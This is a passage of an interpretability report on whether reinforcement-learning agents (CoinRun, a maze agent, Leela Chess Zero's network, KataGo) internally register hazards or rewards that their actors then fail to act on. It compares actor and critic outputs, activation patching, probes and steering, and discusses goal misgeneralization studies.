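As in CoinRun, the researchers had not found every detector. Editing all 11 channels steered the agent less effectively than moving the cheese. Subtracting the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it often made the agent behave as if there were no cheese, but adding the difference did not change how strongly the agent sought the cheese. Increasing a direction may therefore fail to strengthen a behaviour even when the direction is necessary for it.

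*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, describes a different edit to a CoinRun agent with memory. Whenever the agent's internal state moved in the direction associated with saws, the researchers moved it in the direction associated with boxes, which are safe to land on. The draft reports that the agent then jumped onto saws much more often, but gives no figures. If the result holds up, it suggests that the actor uses the saw direction to distinguish hazards from safe objects, not just as a general signal to jump.

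Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained agents to reach a goal on a small grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. During training, they penalised long connections between units in the actor's network, which divided it into one module for horizontal movement and one for vertical movement. No module handled obstacles alone, so removing a module would not remove only hazard detection. As the penalty increased, the actor relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles. The critic was a separate network without this penalty, so it might have continued to respond to obstacles the actor was starting to ignore. Soligo and colleagues analysed only the actor, but their setup would be convenient for testing this.

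Some ablations are too destructive to reveal much about hazards. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), removing the active units from one layer of a Pong-playing agent reduced its score to −21, the worst possible, whether there were 64 active units or only one. Because the agent lost every point, the ablation must have damaged much more than its response to one object. *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) removes individual connections instead and calculates exactly how each removal affects safety, using model checking, a mathematical analysis of the situations an agent can reach. For a simple enough game, model checking could replace a test on 10,000 random levels.

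Jucys and colleagues found that removing the output of a single attention head (a component that retrieves information from earlier frames) changed VPT's actions only when the agent was already uncertain what to do. The way scores are converted to probabilities partly explains this. If an edit lowers the favoured action's score by 2 relative to the alternatives, a probability of 0.50 falls to 0.12, but a probability of 0.9999 falls only to 0.9993. A nearly certain actor can therefore appear to ignore a hazard even when its scores respond strongly, so researchers should compare the scores as well as the probabilities.

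### A test at the last layer

The actor and critic separate only at the CoinRun network's last layer. Let h be the 512 activations that both outputs receive. Each output has its own row of 512 weights, w, and a constant, b:

V = w₀·h + b₀

zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ, for actions i = 1 to 9.

Let d be the change in h when a saw appears in an otherwise identical frame. The value estimate changes by w₀·d, and the score for action i changes by wᵢ·d. Adding the same number to all nine scores leaves the action probabilities unchanged, and *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) includes a proof that no other change to the scores does. The saw therefore has no effect on the action probabilities if and only if w₁·d = w₂·d = … = w₉·d.

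If a saw lowers the value estimate by 0.30 and raises all nine action scores by 0.4, the critic responds but the policy doesn't change, because action probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If the score for jumping instead rises by 2.4 while the other eight rise by 0.4, the odds of jumping are multiplied by e² ≈ 7.4, so a jump probability of 0.10 becomes 0.45.

We should expect a network to have directions that affect the value estimate but not the policy. Keeping the policy the same imposes only eight conditions on the 512 numbers in h, which leaves at least 504 independent directions. Some of them will change the value estimate unless the critic's row is a combination of the differences between the actor's rows. It would be more informative to know whether real saws change h mainly in one of these directions.

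Trained networks use directions that have little direct effect on their outputs. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that some units in GPT-2 write almost entirely to directions that the last layer maps almost to zero. Similarly, *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* describes earlier findings that activity in the motor cortex builds up before a movement in a pattern that does not drive the muscles, then switches to one that does.

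The brain example suggests a complication for agents with memory, because information that does not affect the current action may affect a later one. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles and found an internal plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. A hazard could change such a plan well before it changed any of the agent's moves. The CoinRun network recalculates all 512 activations from each image, so anything its actor does not use immediately is lost.

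Two edits could test the last layer directly. Both remove a row's response to the saw by replacing w with w − (w·d)d/‖d‖².

Editing only the critic's row would leave every action and the death rate unchanged, as would deleting the whole value head, so the edit would provide no new evidence about the actor.

Editing only the actor's nine rows is more informative. If deaths by saw rose towards 32%, the actor had relied on d to avoid saws. If they stayed near 0.37%, the actor either was using other directions to avoid saws or did not need the information in d. The critic might then respond to something the actor does not use, but the agent would not be ignoring a danger, because it would still be avoiding the saws.

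If deaths did rise, the edited agent could become a deliberately built example of an agent that registers a danger but does not act on it. The critic would first need retraining, because it learned from an agent that nearly always dodged saws, so a saw may hardly lower its value estimate. The researcher could freeze everything else and retrain the critic's row on games played by the edited agent. The estimate should then fall when a saw is in the way. The original actor's rows would show that the 512 activations still contained enough information to avoid the saw. Researchers could use such an agent to check whether their methods detect the fault, though it would not show that the fault arises naturally.

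The main practical difficulty is that d may vary between saws. The player must jump over a saw just ahead but can ignore one behind it, and the researchers found the later layers much harder to interpret than the third convolutional layer. The edit might have to remove several directions, which would increase the risk of damaging other abilities. Measuring w₀·d and the nine values of wᵢ·d separately for each pair of frames avoids this problem and requires no edit. This method needs a shared last layer, so it would not work on the agents with separate trunks that Garcin and colleagues trained. The weights of the original and edited CoinRun networks are public, so a researcher could take these measurements without training a new agent.

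## A platform-game agent whose actor and critic learned different goals

The CoinRun agent in the previous section always found the coin at the far end of the level, so its success doesn't show whether it was heading for the coin or just for the end. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) separated these possibilities in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by moving the coin. An expanded 2022 version, with Langosco as first author, also examined the critic, which had learned a different goal from the actor. Neither goal was to get the coin.

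### An agent that runs past the coin

The researchers trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right end. Its actor and critic were two heads on a shared trunk, and the network had no memory. They then tested the agent on new levels with the coin in random places. It still dodged obstacles and enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

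The 2022 version calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that out of distribution, an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The reward function rewarded only the coin, so it was not at fault. But in every training level, reaching the end and getting the coin earned the same reward, so the reward favoured neither goal. Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to go right because that is simpler, requiring much the same action everywhere.

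An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way, and it got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The gap is too large to be chance, but it could exist because the trained agent is better at staying alive. The agent's behavior in one level is stronger evidence that it ignores the coin. It jumped against the right wall over and over while the coin lay behind it.

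Slightly more varied training largely prevents the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

### What the critic responds to

To see what the critic had learned, Koch and colleagues compared its average value estimate on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The coin made no statistically significant difference at any stage.

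The result matters most at the end of the level, where the critic's estimate was high whether or not the coin was there. A high estimate is accurate when the coin is there, because the agent is about to collect it. Without the coin, this agent will keep pushing to the right and get no reward, so the true value is close to zero. The critic had apparently learned to treat the end of the level, rather than the coin, as the sign that a reward was near.

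It is less certain that the coin had no effect on the critic at all, because effects in different frames can cancel out in an average. If a coin raised the estimate by 0.04 in a fifth of the frames and lowered it by 0.01 in the rest, the average effect would be zero. The researchers also mapped which pixels the estimate was most sensitive to. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they acknowledge that the coin might matter somewhat.

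*Understanding RL Vision*, the 2020 study of the agent in the previous section, contains a hint of such a mixed effect. At one point that agent's value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step, because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The shape was next to a wall, where coins always were in training. A coin in the open might have raised the estimate less.

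### A wall the agent can pass through

The end wall normally stops the agent, so an agent whose goal is to reach the wall behaves the same as one whose goal is to go right. Koch and colleagues therefore built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and was lower once the agent had gone through. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, the agent should have stayed at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. From this result, we can be 95% confident that the agent would stop there less than about 2.6% of the time.

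Koch and colleagues conclude that the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". A proxy here is a stand-in goal that coincides with the real one in training but can diverge from it later. Reaching the wall was the critic's proxy for getting the coin, and moving right was the actor's proxy for reaching the wall.

The way PPO trains the actor makes this plausible. The agent used γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, so a reward k steps after an action is weighted by (0.999 × 0.95)ᵏ in that action's advantage estimate. The weight is about 0.35 for an action 20 steps before the coin and about 0.005 for one 100 steps before, so nearly all the credit for the earlier action comes from the critic's estimates along the way. Early in a level, the actor was in effect learning to do whatever raised the critic's estimate, which in training almost always meant going right.

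But the two outputs could also have learned different proxies independently, because they serve different functions. "Go right" was a good enough rule for choosing actions in nearly every training frame, but it is useless for predicting when the reward will come. The sight of the end wall is a good predictor of that. The permeable-wall result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The meaning of the peak is also somewhat uncertain. The frames beyond the wall looked unlike anything in training, so the lower estimates there may reflect unfamiliarity more than a preference for the wall. The actor also had no chance to learn to stop at the wall, because in training the coin ended the level there.

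More training in the new levels would probably have changed the outputs of both the actor and the critic. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.95 at the wall and 0.70 just beyond it. Passing through gives a prediction error of 0.999 × 0.70 − 0.95 ≈ −0.25, while standing still gives about −0.001. At first, PPO would make passing through less likely. But since no reward arrived at the wall, the critic's estimate there would fall, removing the reason to stay.

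### Disagreement without hidden knowledge

The critic's estimates before and after the wall imply that staying is better than going on, but the actor goes on anyway. This is a stronger disagreement than a drop in value with an unchanged policy. An earlier section described comparing estimates like this as a way to tell an ignored danger from an unavoidable one.

Yet the critic is not right about anything the actor gets wrong. There is no coin at the wall, so staying there would earn nothing. The best move is to go back for the coin, but neither output favours it. Disagreement between an actor and a critic is therefore not by itself evidence that either one represents the relevant fact.

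The same thing could happen with a hazard. If every saw in training stood in front of a red wall, the critic might learn to lower its estimate at red walls. An agent that ran past a red wall with no saw would then seem to be ignoring a danger.

It helps to ask three separate questions about an object:

| Question | For a coin | For a saw | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it detected? | The network's activations carry the information that a coin is there | They carry the information that a saw is there | Probe or patch the trunk |
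| Is it valued? | The coin changes the critic's estimate | The saw lowers the estimate | Add or remove only that object and read the critic |
| Is it pursued or avoided? | The agent goes to the coin wherever it is | The agent steers clear of the saw wherever it is | Move the object and watch the agent |

An agent that registers a danger without acting on it would detect the saw but fail to avoid it, and its critic would usually assign the saw a negative value. The experiments of Koch and colleagues show that the agent does not pursue the coin and that, on average, its critic does not value it. They do not show whether the network detects the coin. If the coin itself changed the actor's or the critic's output, the network would have to be detecting it, but the trunk may still represent a coin that changes neither output.

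*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a stricter test of pursuit to these agents, based on a formal definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would stop working towards that outcome once something else guaranteed it. The agent trained with the coin always at the end would behave the same way even if the coin were guaranteed, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places would change its behaviour, so it did intend to get the coin. This test still concerns only what agents do, not what they detect.

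### Whether the network detects the coin

In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), which preceded the 2022 version, team members jbkjr and Langosco used the tools from *Understanding RL Vision* to examine how the agent from that study represented coins. They first checked that this agent also ignored a coin that had moved. In ordinary levels, one feature responded to coins, and the coin contributed positively to the value estimate. In levels with the coin in random places, the coin generally no longer contributed positively, and several features responded to coins, some of which also responded to saws or coloured ground. The two researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive.

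Jacob Hilton, first author of *Understanding RL Vision*, praised the experiments in a comment but raised several problems with this part. The agent had learned on the original version of CoinRun, but the test levels came from the later Procgen version, which lacks the small grey squares that show the player's speed. The test images therefore differed from the training images more than the researchers may have realised, and the missing squares could have disturbed the features as much as the moved coin did.

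Hilton's other main objection was to how they chose which directions in the activations to examine. They had used the levels with moved coins both to find the most important directions and to measure how much each one contributed to the value estimate. A coin direction might have affected the estimate too weakly to be selected. He suggested finding the directions in ordinary levels and then measuring their contributions in the altered ones. He also warned that the method labels a feature by the images that activate it most, so a feature that gives coins only a small weight can still have coins in most of its examples.

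He also pointed out that a coin direction could lose its influence in two ways. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an unusual place (a failure to detect the coin, in the terms used above), or the later layers might give that response less weight in the value estimate (a failure to value it). He thought it was probably a mixture of both. None of the other four comments under the post replies to him.

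The 2022 experiment avoids the first two problems because the researchers trained and tested their own agents on the Procgen version, and comparing value estimates doesn't require choosing any directions. But the experiment can't show whether the coin's influence disappears in the early layers or the later ones. To find out, a researcher could take the coin direction from ordinary levels and check whether it still activates when the coin moves. If it does, copying that activation into a frame without a coin would show whether the later layers still use it.

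Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found indirect evidence that detection fails. They trained a CoinRun agent in the usual way, tested it with moved coins, and let it hand over individual steps to an expert agent that had learned to find the moved coins. When uncertainty in its action probabilities triggered the requests for help, the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, long after passing the coin.

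Trinh and colleagues then trained two helper policies, directly on the test levels, to decide when to call the expert. The first received the raw image and called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. It called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges, and its calls did not seem to depend on where the coin was. They take this to suggest that the agent's internal state "does not represent the coin at all".

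That goes further than the evidence, because a policy can fail to use information that its input contains. The second helper learned to earn rewards, and many coins lay on ledges, so asking near ledges worked well whether or not the helper could locate the coin. The first helper's success shows that using the coin's position helps, so the fact that the second helper didn't use it is some evidence that the information was missing or hard to extract. Training a probe on the same activations to detect whether a coin is in view would be a much more direct test, and the results might differ between earlier layers and the second-to-last.

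Armstrong and colleagues' solution to the CoinRun problem doesn't settle the question either. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, compared images from training with unlabelled images from the new levels and proposed two possible goals, going right and getting the coin. After a person chose the second, the resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The images therefore contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, but this result isn't evidence that the standard agent's network had retained that information, because ACE worked from the images.

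### Later work on what such agents pursue

The clearest case of detection comes from a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained with cheese always near the top right corner. As described earlier, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in this network that track the cheese. They also found that the cheese influences where the agent goes. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time, and did so more often when the cheese was close. Setting one of the network's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, though it sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

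This looks more like a trade-off between two goals than an unused fact. The same signal can determine the agent's action when the saw is near but be outweighed when it is further away. Before concluding that an actor ignores a saw, a researcher should therefore vary the saw's distance and how strongly the agent is drawn elsewhere.

A network may also detect something cruder than the object a researcher has in mind. In another of the original experiments, an agent that had learned to find a yellow gem chose a yellow star over a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version and traced this kind of preference to agents detecting the goal through one colour channel of the image. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and the preference could change when they changed only the random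 seed and retrained. A gap between one agent's actor and critic might be equally accidental, so it would be worth repeating the permeable-wall test on many agents trained with different seeds.

Newer studies of goal misgeneralization have mostly continued to measure behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) improves the choice of training levels and checks that agents with low scores are competently pursuing a proxy rather than playing badly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, in one or two stages, and then offered them pairs of objects in new mazes. A single score per object correctly predicted an agent's preference (the object it reached more often) in 89.73% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, so preferences outside training were far from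 random.

Some of their results may help explain why the coin had so little effect on the actor. When the goals of the two stages shared a feature, such as colour, agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than when the goals shared nothing. An agent seems to gain little from learning a second feature when the first already predicts success. In CoinRun, once going right reliably led to the reward, training may have done little to make the actor respond to the coin as well. This is a guess about what happens inside the network, because Brown and Young predict preferences from an agent's training history and do not examine its activations or its critic.

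Two recent studies do examine agents' internals, though in different agents. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which a person can read directly. In a small grid world with lava, reading the tree showed before any test that the agent had not learned a general way to reach the goal, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Getting stuck is arguably a loss of skill rather than the skilful pursuit of a wrong goal. But a readable policy is useful for studying hazards because a researcher can check whether any of its rules depends on where the lava is.

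*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language model that moves through a grid. The researchers used probes to decode the model's internal map of the grid, then judged its moves against both that map and the real grid. A move that looks foolish on the real grid may be sensible on the model's map, in which case the model failed to detect something about the grid. A move that is poor even on the decoded map is better evidence that the model had information it didn't use.

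Mini and colleagues studied the maze agent's policy but not its critic. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with an actor-critic method, so a researcher could compare the critic's value estimates with and without the cheese in mazes where the agent heads for the corner. If adding the cheese raised the estimate, and raised it more after a forced step towards the cheese than after one towards the corner, the agent would be passing up a reward that its network both detects and values. That would be close to the pattern this report is about, with a missed reward instead of a danger.

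## A chess network that finds the winning move and plays another

In the levels with a permeable wall, CoinRun's actor and critic disagreed, but neither favoured going back for the coin. A chess network provides a case where the value estimates are mostly right but the choice of move is wrong. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranks the winning move first at some earlier layer but not in its output. In 97.0% of them, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network prefers. This appears to be strong evidence that the network has information it does not use, although the value head does not predict a win either when it receives the puzzle position itself.

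The network comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero in its design and training. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the board's 64 squares. Its policy and value heads share all 15 layers, and the value head outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The full engine searches when it plays, but most of the experiments use the network alone, which processes the position once and plays the move with the highest policy probability.

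### Reading a move from each layer

The policy head normally receives the activations from the last layer. The logit lens, a technique first used on language models, gives it the activations from an earlier layer instead, which shows roughly what the network would output if the remaining layers added nothing. Leela's network rescales its activations after every step, so Sandmann and colleagues kept the later rescaling and set the later layers' other contributions to zero.

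In one of their puzzles, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. The lens gives these probabilities for that move and for the move the network finally prefers, a retreat of the queen to c8 (layer numbers start at 0):

| Layer | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| 6 | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
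| Output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The retreat loses, and Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle like this "forgotten". On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 88.6%, and their figures imply that about 450 of the puzzles it missed were forgotten. The 8,648 puzzles come from a larger search for difficult examples. In that set, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaces the right move with a quiet one, which neither captures nor gives check.

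*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on some language models, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and warned that a network may represent the same feature differently at different layers. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a small translator for each layer to match the network's final output, but this would tend to remove the disagreement that defines a forgotten puzzle. Sandmann and colleagues instead tested the logit lens readings by having each layer's policy play chess. The ratings rose from 609 at layer 0 to 1117 at layer 11, 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the whole network, so the readings contain information about good moves.

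When an early layer ranks the right move first, that is poor evidence that the network has computed why the move wins. The early layers seem to favor captures in general, and 77.9% of the solutions in the forgotten set are captures. At layer 0 of the queen puzzle, for example, the four most probable moves are all queen captures.

### Whether the network still looks ahead

The methods in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* provide better evidence. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) developed them on about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker network does not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook move should affect its choice of the knight move.

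They began with activation patching. They made a small change to the board that spoiled the solution, then copied activations from the altered board into a run on the original, one square and layer at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the right first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, patching the most important remaining square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by an average of only 0.55.

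One attention head in layer 12 has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, each of which controls how much information passes from one square to another. Zeroing only the weight that brings information from the third move's square to the first move's lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect. A probe identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on a copy of the network with random weights.

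Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three tests on forgotten puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects. They found look-ahead in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test, counting it as present when patching the third move's square did more damage than 95% of patches on random squares. Zeroing the single attention weight again lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In the queen puzzle, zeroing that weight cut the final probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

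The probes reached 79% on forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones. Some of that gap may come from the puzzles themselves, because probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten set. The probes also require the square where the first move lands, and the researchers supplied the right move because the network does not choose it in the forgotten puzzles. The result shows that the activations contain the follow-up to the right move, but not that the network treats that line as the best one.

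*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) makes this distinction more important. It found signs that the network considers several lines of play at once, and that spoiling one line often makes it switch to another. So the winning line in a forgotten puzzle might be one candidate among several.

In the most useful test, Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the earlier layers' solution depends on look-ahead. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. When they zeroed the one weight, the move lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 5.8% for the head's most active other weight. When they also zeroed the corresponding weight in a layer 13 head, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control. These figures are lower bounds, since the information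 can take other routes. They make it hard to dismiss the solutions as lucky guesses, though look-ahead may not have produced all of them.

### What the value head predicts before and after the move

So far the evidence concerns the policy. The averages for the value head, from the viewpoint of the player to move in the puzzle, are:

| Value head's prediction | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
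|---|---|---|
| Win, at the puzzle position | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Draw, at the puzzle position | 42.1% | 21.6% |
| Loss, at the puzzle position | 36.3% | 15.4% |
| Win, after the right move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

The 97.0% figure comes from comparing the positions after two different moves. The researchers played the right move on one board and the network's preferred move on another, then ran the network on both. In the queen puzzle, the value head gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture on f1 and 0.3% after the retreat. Before either move, it gives Black 1.4%.

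These readings do not contradict one another, because they have different inputs. Once the queen has captured on f1, the network no longer has to find the capture and has one fewer move to work out before checkmate. Readings taken after a move therefore do not show what the network registered when it chose. Before the move, the value head does not rate the position as a likely win, which is consistent with the policy's choice of another move.

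The way Sandmann and colleagues selected the puzzles may also have raised the 97.0%. They kept only puzzles in which the network gives more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves in the winning line. This is a sensible way to find cases where the network can play the continuation, but it favours positions that the network handles well after the first move, so the share could be lower among forgotten puzzles in general.

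### Checking the value head against the policy

If the value head's estimate is low because the policy is likely to miss the win, the readings before and after the move should fit together in a particular way. The Bellman equation describes how:

V(s) = Σ π(m|s) · V(s after m),

where the sum is over all legal moves m, and every value is from the viewpoint of the player choosing the move. This is the same average that gave the platform agent a value of 0.45 at the saw. Sandmann and colleagues calculated the right-hand side for every puzzle and compared it with the value head's direct reading, V(s).

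Averaged over the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct reading of 21.6%. They then used Stockfish, another strong chess engine, to sort the moves by how good they really are:

| Type of move | Policy's probability | Chance of winning afterwards | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right move | 16.9% | 75.7% | 12.8% |
| Leads to a roughly equal position | 28.3% | 15.3% | 4.3% |
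| Leaves the player slightly better | 8.4% | 36.4% | 3.1% |
| Leaves the player slightly worse | 18.7% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Loses | 27.0% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Another winning move | 0.7% | 47.0% | 0.3% |

Each contribution is the policy's probability for a move multiplied by the chance of winning after it. The right move supplies more than half of the total, even though the policy gives it only about one chance in six. The other moves share the remaining 83% of the probability, and the value head gives an average chance of winning of about 12% after them. An estimate of 22% before the right move is therefore consistent with one of 76% after it.

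The two sides also nearly match for the probability of losing in solved puzzles, at 15.4% and 16.0%. They match less well for draws. The value head's draw probability at the puzzle position is higher than the equation implies, by about 6 percentage points in forgotten puzzles and 8 in solved ones.

Similar averages can hide large differences in individual puzzles. For several examples, Sandmann and colleagues published both the move probabilities and the value head's reading after each move, which is enough to apply the equation to each puzzle separately. In the queen puzzle, the equation gives about 6%, but the direct reading is 1.4%. In four others it gives roughly 12%, 12%, 29% and 32%, against direct readings of 1.8%, 4.5%, 12.3% and 20.0%. In all five, the value head's direct reading is lower than the policy's own probability on the right move would justify, though five examples are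 too few to establish a pattern. Nothing in these puzzles suggests that the critic registers something the actor has missed.

The check also does not show that the direct readings are accurate. The value head was trained on games in which a search chose the moves, and such a search nearly always finds the solution. In forgotten puzzles, it gives the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits. Replacing the policy's 16.9% with 93.1% would put the chance of winning at about 70%, so the value head's 21.6% is much too low as a forecast of the games it trained on. Both heads seem to make the same mistake at the puzzle position, which is unsurprising since they share every layer below them.

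The full engine can correct the mistake because, before it chooses a move, its search evaluates later positions that the network on its own never receives. When the engine may evaluate only one position, it plays the policy's top move and so solves none of the forgotten puzzles. It solves 53.7% of them with 8 positions, 92.0% with 128, and 99.1% with 2,048. With enough search, the engine therefore usually finds the value head's high estimate for the position after the right move and plays that move.

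### Steering the network away from caution

The last layers shift the network's preference away from moves that the earlier layers favoured. Much of the change happens in the final layer's feed-forward part, which processes each square separately after attention has moved information between squares. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first just before that step.

To find out what changes, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed measures of chess concepts from an old version of Stockfish, such as the safety of one's own king and the threats the opponent is making. For each layer they calculated

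Δc = Σ π(m|s) · [c(s after m) − c(s)],

which is the average effect of that layer's preferred moves on a concept c. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

This shift could accompany the forgetting without causing it, so they tested it with activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a network's activations as it runs. For each concept, they calculated the direction that would most increase the network's preference for that concept, averaged over 10,000 positions from computer chess games. They then added or subtracted a multiple of that direction at all 64 squares.

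The best setting reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats at layer 13. It raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4% on puzzles that had not been used to choose the strength of the intervention. Over the whole general set, the network newly solved 519 puzzles and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Random directions had much less effect.

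That is good evidence that a push against caution is enough to restore most forgotten solutions, but weaker evidence that caution alone had suppressed them. With the same setting, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to uncover. Steering may partly work by making bold moves more likely, and bold moves are correct far more often in chess puzzles than in ordinary positions.

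Sandmann and colleagues examined a version of this objection by measuring how well each concept distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that distinguished them better also tended to steer better, but the correlations were moderate, at 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles and 0.37 for the best overall solve rate. Three of the four safety-related concepts worked clearly better than this relationship predicted. In the forgotten puzzles recovered by steering at layer 2, the right move's probability stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds appeared only in the final layer. Steering at layer 2 seems to have weakened the final layer's override more than it improved the earlier solution.

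The override usually does more good than harm. The complete network is rated about 600 points higher than the layer 13 policy. Of the puzzles the complete network solves, the layer 13 policy finds the right first move in only 76.7%. Preferring safe moves is reasonable for a player that often cannot calculate everything, and the forgotten puzzles are exceptions where this preference fails.

### Whether training asked for the safe move

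The policy head is trained to imitate a search, but that search rarely preferred the safe move in these positions, so accurate imitation is unlikely to explain the network's choice. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search with its original training settings on every puzzle, and its most visited move was the right one in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles. They also used the policy's training loss to measure how closely each layer's probabilities matched the search's visit counts. The next-to-last layer was closer than the final one in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones.

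Training would therefore have pushed the network towards the solutions if these positions had come up, but they most likely never did. This fits the earlier expectation that a gap lasts longest in situations the agent has rarely met. The final layer seems to have learned a preference that suits ordinary games and to apply it in positions where it is wrong.

### A missed win is not an ignored danger

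Leela's network fails to act on an opportunity, and the override makes its play more cautious. The case illustrates the structure of the inference well, because separate experiments establish that a better move exists, that the shared layers contain information about where it leads, and that the output favours another move, but it does not show an agent ignoring a danger. Although missing a win can lose the game, in the queen puzzle the value head already gives Black a 96.0% chance of losing, and the network responds with a retreat.

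The actor's failure is also partial. The policy still gives the right move an average probability of 16.9%, and a puzzle counts as solved only if the right move is ranked first. A network that gave the right move 30% and a worse one 32% would fail the puzzle, but it would be odd to say it ignored the solution.

Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say exactly how the network implements its preference for safety. Stockfish's concepts are stand-ins for whatever the network represents, and they cover only the immediate effect of a single move. Forgotten puzzles also appeared in four other Leela networks, but the researchers patched, ablated and steered only one network. The results do not show whether the override comes from something specific to chess, from the unusual way this network rescales its activations, or from a more general tendency in neural networks.

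The same methods could test for an ignored danger. A researcher would collect positions in which only one move prevents checkmate and look for those where a middle layer ranks that move highest but the final output ranks an attacking move highest. The researcher would then remove the threat, leave the rest of the board unchanged, and check whether the value head's estimate of winning changes before the next move. If the estimate rose sharply, and patching showed that information about the threat reached the final layer, the value head would provide the evidence missing from the forgotten puzzles.

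## Go and AlphaZero: when the value estimate is the part that is wrong

The chess network's value head was too pessimistic about positions that the full engine usually wins. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, can be too optimistic. Shortly before it loses a huge group of stones, it often estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. Its moves also do nothing to save the group, so neither the actor nor the critic registers the danger.

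### A trap that a beginner could avoid

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 board, and the winner is whoever controls more of it at the end. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills the last of them captures the whole group. A cyclic group loops back and connects to itself, usually with enemy stones inside the loop. Such groups are rare in normal play.

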